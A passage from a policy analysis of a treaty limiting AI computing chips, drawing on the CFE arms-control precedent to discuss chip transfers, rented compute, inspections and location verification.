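The size of the ceilings matters as much as the unit they are measured in. If the ally's ceiling were 10,000 H100-equivalents, it could accept all the surplus H100s under a limit measured in computing power, and 20,000 H100-equivalents would remain.

Equal scrapping leaves the same amount of computing power as a ban on transfers, but the ally is better off because its 3,155 H100s would use about 2.2 megawatts before cooling, compared with 4 megawatts for its old A100s. If the aim is to limit computing power, equal scrapping is a better rule than a ban.

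### How the CFE states changed their own rules

The CFE Treaty's limits for two opposing groups no longer made sense once Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic joined NATO in 1999. Thirty states signed the *Agreement on Adaptation of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (1999) in Istanbul to revise the rules on ceilings. It never entered into force because NATO's members would not ratify it while Russian troops remained in Georgia and Moldova.

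The agreement would have replaced the group limits with national ceilings and added these rules:

- A state could raise its ceiling only if one or more others lowered theirs by the same amount in the same category and consented to the increase. They no longer had to be its allies.
- If a state lowered its ceiling on its own initiative, nobody else gained a right to raise theirs.
- In any five-year period, a state could raise its tank ceiling by 40 or by 20 percent, whichever was greater, but never by more than 150. The maximum was 250 for armoured combat vehicles and 100 for artillery. Larger increases needed the consent of every party.
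- A state still had to give 90 days' notice of any change, but if the change needed everyone's consent, any party could now block it by objecting within 60 days.
- A state that wanted to move part of its allowance from storage to active units had to give up four weapons from its national ceiling for each one it activated.

The new Article VIII had no equivalent of paragraph 8, the original cascading rule. States had to eliminate weapons above their national ceilings "only by means of reduction". Read literally, that wording would have stopped a state from giving away its surplus instead of scrapping it. This mattered little by 1999, because states had largely finished their reductions.

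These rules would not have stopped Turkey from adding 948 armoured combat vehicles in the early 1990s, because they all fitted under its existing ceiling. The CFE states also set their ceilings well above what they held. In 1999, NATO's members and the three newcomers proposed ceilings totalling 80,472 weapons but held 64,091, according to figures published by the Arms Control Association. The United States offered to cut its tank ceiling from 4,006 to 1,812, which was still more than twice what it had in Europe.

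### Counting rented chips twice

The 1999 agreement also gave each state with land in the treaty area a territorial ceiling on the ground weapons there, whoever owned them. An American tank in Germany would have counted towards both the United States' national ceiling and Germany's territorial one.

The same idea would also work for rented chips. If the donor transferred 3,155 H100s and rented them back, it could use 13,155 H100s in total under a limit of 10,000. If rented chips counted against the user as well as the host, the donor would have to switch off 3,155 of its own.

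A rented chip may serve many customers in a day, so an agreement would have to count average use over a month or so. Cloud companies already record chip-hours for billing. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates these records as usable now but notes that they do not combine use across companies or cover chips that owners run themselves.

A government could evade the rule by splitting its rentals between providers or using front companies. To prevent this, providers would have to identify their large customers and report them to a central body that could add up each customer's rentals. Many providers would object, since this would reveal a lot about their business.

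### Conditions on use and onward transfer

A donor could forbid the recipient from reselling the chips or using them for certain purposes. Such conditions could stop chips from reaching countries outside the agreement, but they would be as weak as Germany's condition on its armoured carriers if nobody could check them.

American export law already applies to foreign resellers of AI chips. But according to Avellar and Grunewald, Nvidia and server manufacturers are responsible for what distributors do with the chips only if they know that a reseller plans to divert them. An agreement could close this gap by keeping the donor responsible for each chip until the recipient registers it, and making the recipient responsible after that.

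Remote control would make conditions easier to enforce. One design Ansari describes would cut a chip to 1 percent of its normal performance if its licence expired. This approach needs more research, and Ansari thinks many states would refuse to give anyone else so much power over their chips. Sharing control among several governments would reduce the risk of one country abusing it, but nobody has designed such an arrangement in detail.

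Drafters might do better to limit transfer conditions to what inspectors can check, such as a chip's location, its owner and whether it is being used in a large training run. Those conditions would still not cover the use of chips for police surveillance.

### Declaring the surplus before giving it away

NATO members could start transferring surplus tanks to allies 20 months before the CFE Treaty required any country to destroy equipment. A chip agreement could instead forbid transfers until the donor had declared all its large clusters and inspectors had checked them. Otherwise, a donor could ship chips it had never declared and then declare a smaller stock.

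Inspections would take longer than the 120 days the draft allows for declarations. The donor could keep using the chips in the meantime, so the main cost would be their falling resale value. A state might still move chips away before it signed, as the Soviet Union did with its tanks. Drafters could discourage this by basing each state's obligations on the chips it held well before signing.

### What would inspectors check?

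Inspectors would start with the donor's register. The draft requires this register to list each chip's location, type and serial number where available, as well as the connections between chips. Before shipment, inspectors would check a random sample of chips against the register and switch those chips on. They would do the same on arrival, then watch the recipient destroy its old chips and remove them from its own register.

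Inspectors would not have to check every chip. If 500 of the 10,000 chips in a shipment were fake, a random sample of 60 would have about a 95 percent chance of including at least one fake. If only 100 were fake, inspectors would need to check about 300 chips for the same chance.

Inspectors need to see working chips because serial numbers are easy to copy. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server manufacturer Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The men allegedly showed inspectors dummy servers with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers in place of equipment already in China.

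Avellar and Grunewald rated methods that governments or companies could introduce within about a year to check AI chip exports. Most of these methods would also suit transfers between members of an agreement.

| Check | Maturity | Effectiveness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing export documents | Relatively established | Low | Forged papers |
| On-site inspection | Established | High | High cost and staged displays |
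| Live video tour directed by an auditor | Relatively established | Medium | AI-generated video |
| Demanding the return of random chips | Novel | High | Swapped serial numbers |
| Location check by signal delay | Novel | High | No view of chips in transit |
| Audits of rented computing capacity | Novel | Medium | Customers who use several providers |

Inspectors would recall a chip by picking its serial number and giving the owner a day or two to send it to a nearby office. This is cheaper than visiting a data centre, but it requires a central register. Ansari thinks such a register is possible with ordinary engineering work, and easier to keep because so few factories make advanced chips.

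### How location checks work

A trusted server sends a coded question to the chip and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so the chip can be no further away than the distance light travels in half the response time. A reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is within 1,500 kilometres. Timings from several servers narrow the area further. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) uses the same principle to rule out false claims about where rented chips are.

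Locating chips by their response time is less useful near borders. A chip that answers a server in Singapore within one millisecond could be up to 150 kilometres away, possibly in Malaysia. This method also can't locate a chip in a crate, so inspectors would need seals or escorts during a transfer.

Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the software would cost under $1 million and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. These costs are small compared with the price of the chips. Researchers have built a basic version for the H100, and Nvidia is developing its own, which will reportedly appear first on its newer Blackwell chips.

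The chip uses a secret key stored inside it to prove that it sent the reply. Someone with physical access might extract the key and leave a decoy to answer in the chip's place. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose identifying chips by tiny manufacturing differences instead. In a test on 24 Nvidia H200s, their program identified the right chip 98.8 percent of the time from one run, and every time from the better of two runs.

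However, each run took about 2.9 seconds. If a cheat could make the calculation 1 percent faster, the time saved would allow the chip to be almost 3,000 kilometres further away along optical fibre without the server detecting it. Tee and Happel recognise that faster computation could hide a move, and say their method needs much more testing.

A location check also cannot stop a transfer. Current schemes report whether a chip is in the permitted area and leave enforcement to others, according to *5G CATS* (2026), which proposes building enforcement into an extra chip.

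American politics may determine how quickly these checks develop. The Chip Security Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed unanimously in March 2026, would require a way to detect diverted chips to be in place within a year of the bill becoming law. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

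Lawmakers are considering adding the bill to the annual defence bill. Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed a set of chip-export measures for the defence bill in December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026).

The Chip Security Act may not produce the checks a transfer agreement would need. It lets the Commerce Department choose between location signals and other methods, including "periodic" audits. Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that owners could hide evidence before an audit they expected. The department could order surprise visits, but the bill does not require them.

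### Would strict rules keep states out?

Equal scrapping would favour countries that already have many chips. A state with 1,000 A100s could receive about 315 H100s, and a state with none could receive nothing. Cancelling headroom would be even harsher on countries with few chips, because it would make today's unequal distribution permanent. Those countries might reasonably refuse to join.

Drafters could exempt a small quantity of chips from the scrapping rule, for example the first 1,000 H100-equivalents that each state receives. The 1999 agreement would similarly have allowed small armies to grow by a larger percentage. Under its five-year limits, Norway could have raised its original ceiling of 170 tanks by 40, or 24 percent, while Turkey could have raised its ceiling of 2,795 by 150, or 5 percent.

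If 50 countries used the exemption in full, they would gain 50,000 H100-equivalents in total, and each could reach the draft's training limit in about 12 days. They would therefore need the same monitoring as everyone else.

A donor could also pass on part of its ceiling along with its chips, as the 1999 agreement allowed. The total permitted computing power would stay the same, but more of it would belong to poorer countries. Few donors would give up part of their ceiling for nothing, except perhaps to a close ally, but they might sell it.

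Another reply is that countries would have more to lose by staying out, because the draft denies AI chips to states that do not join. This may persuade small states, but Scher and colleagues accept that powerful ones will join only if the agreement serves their interests. The threat also works only if nearly all advanced chip factories are in member states. If a country outside the agreement could make its own chips, denying it foreign ones would give it a stronger reason to do so.
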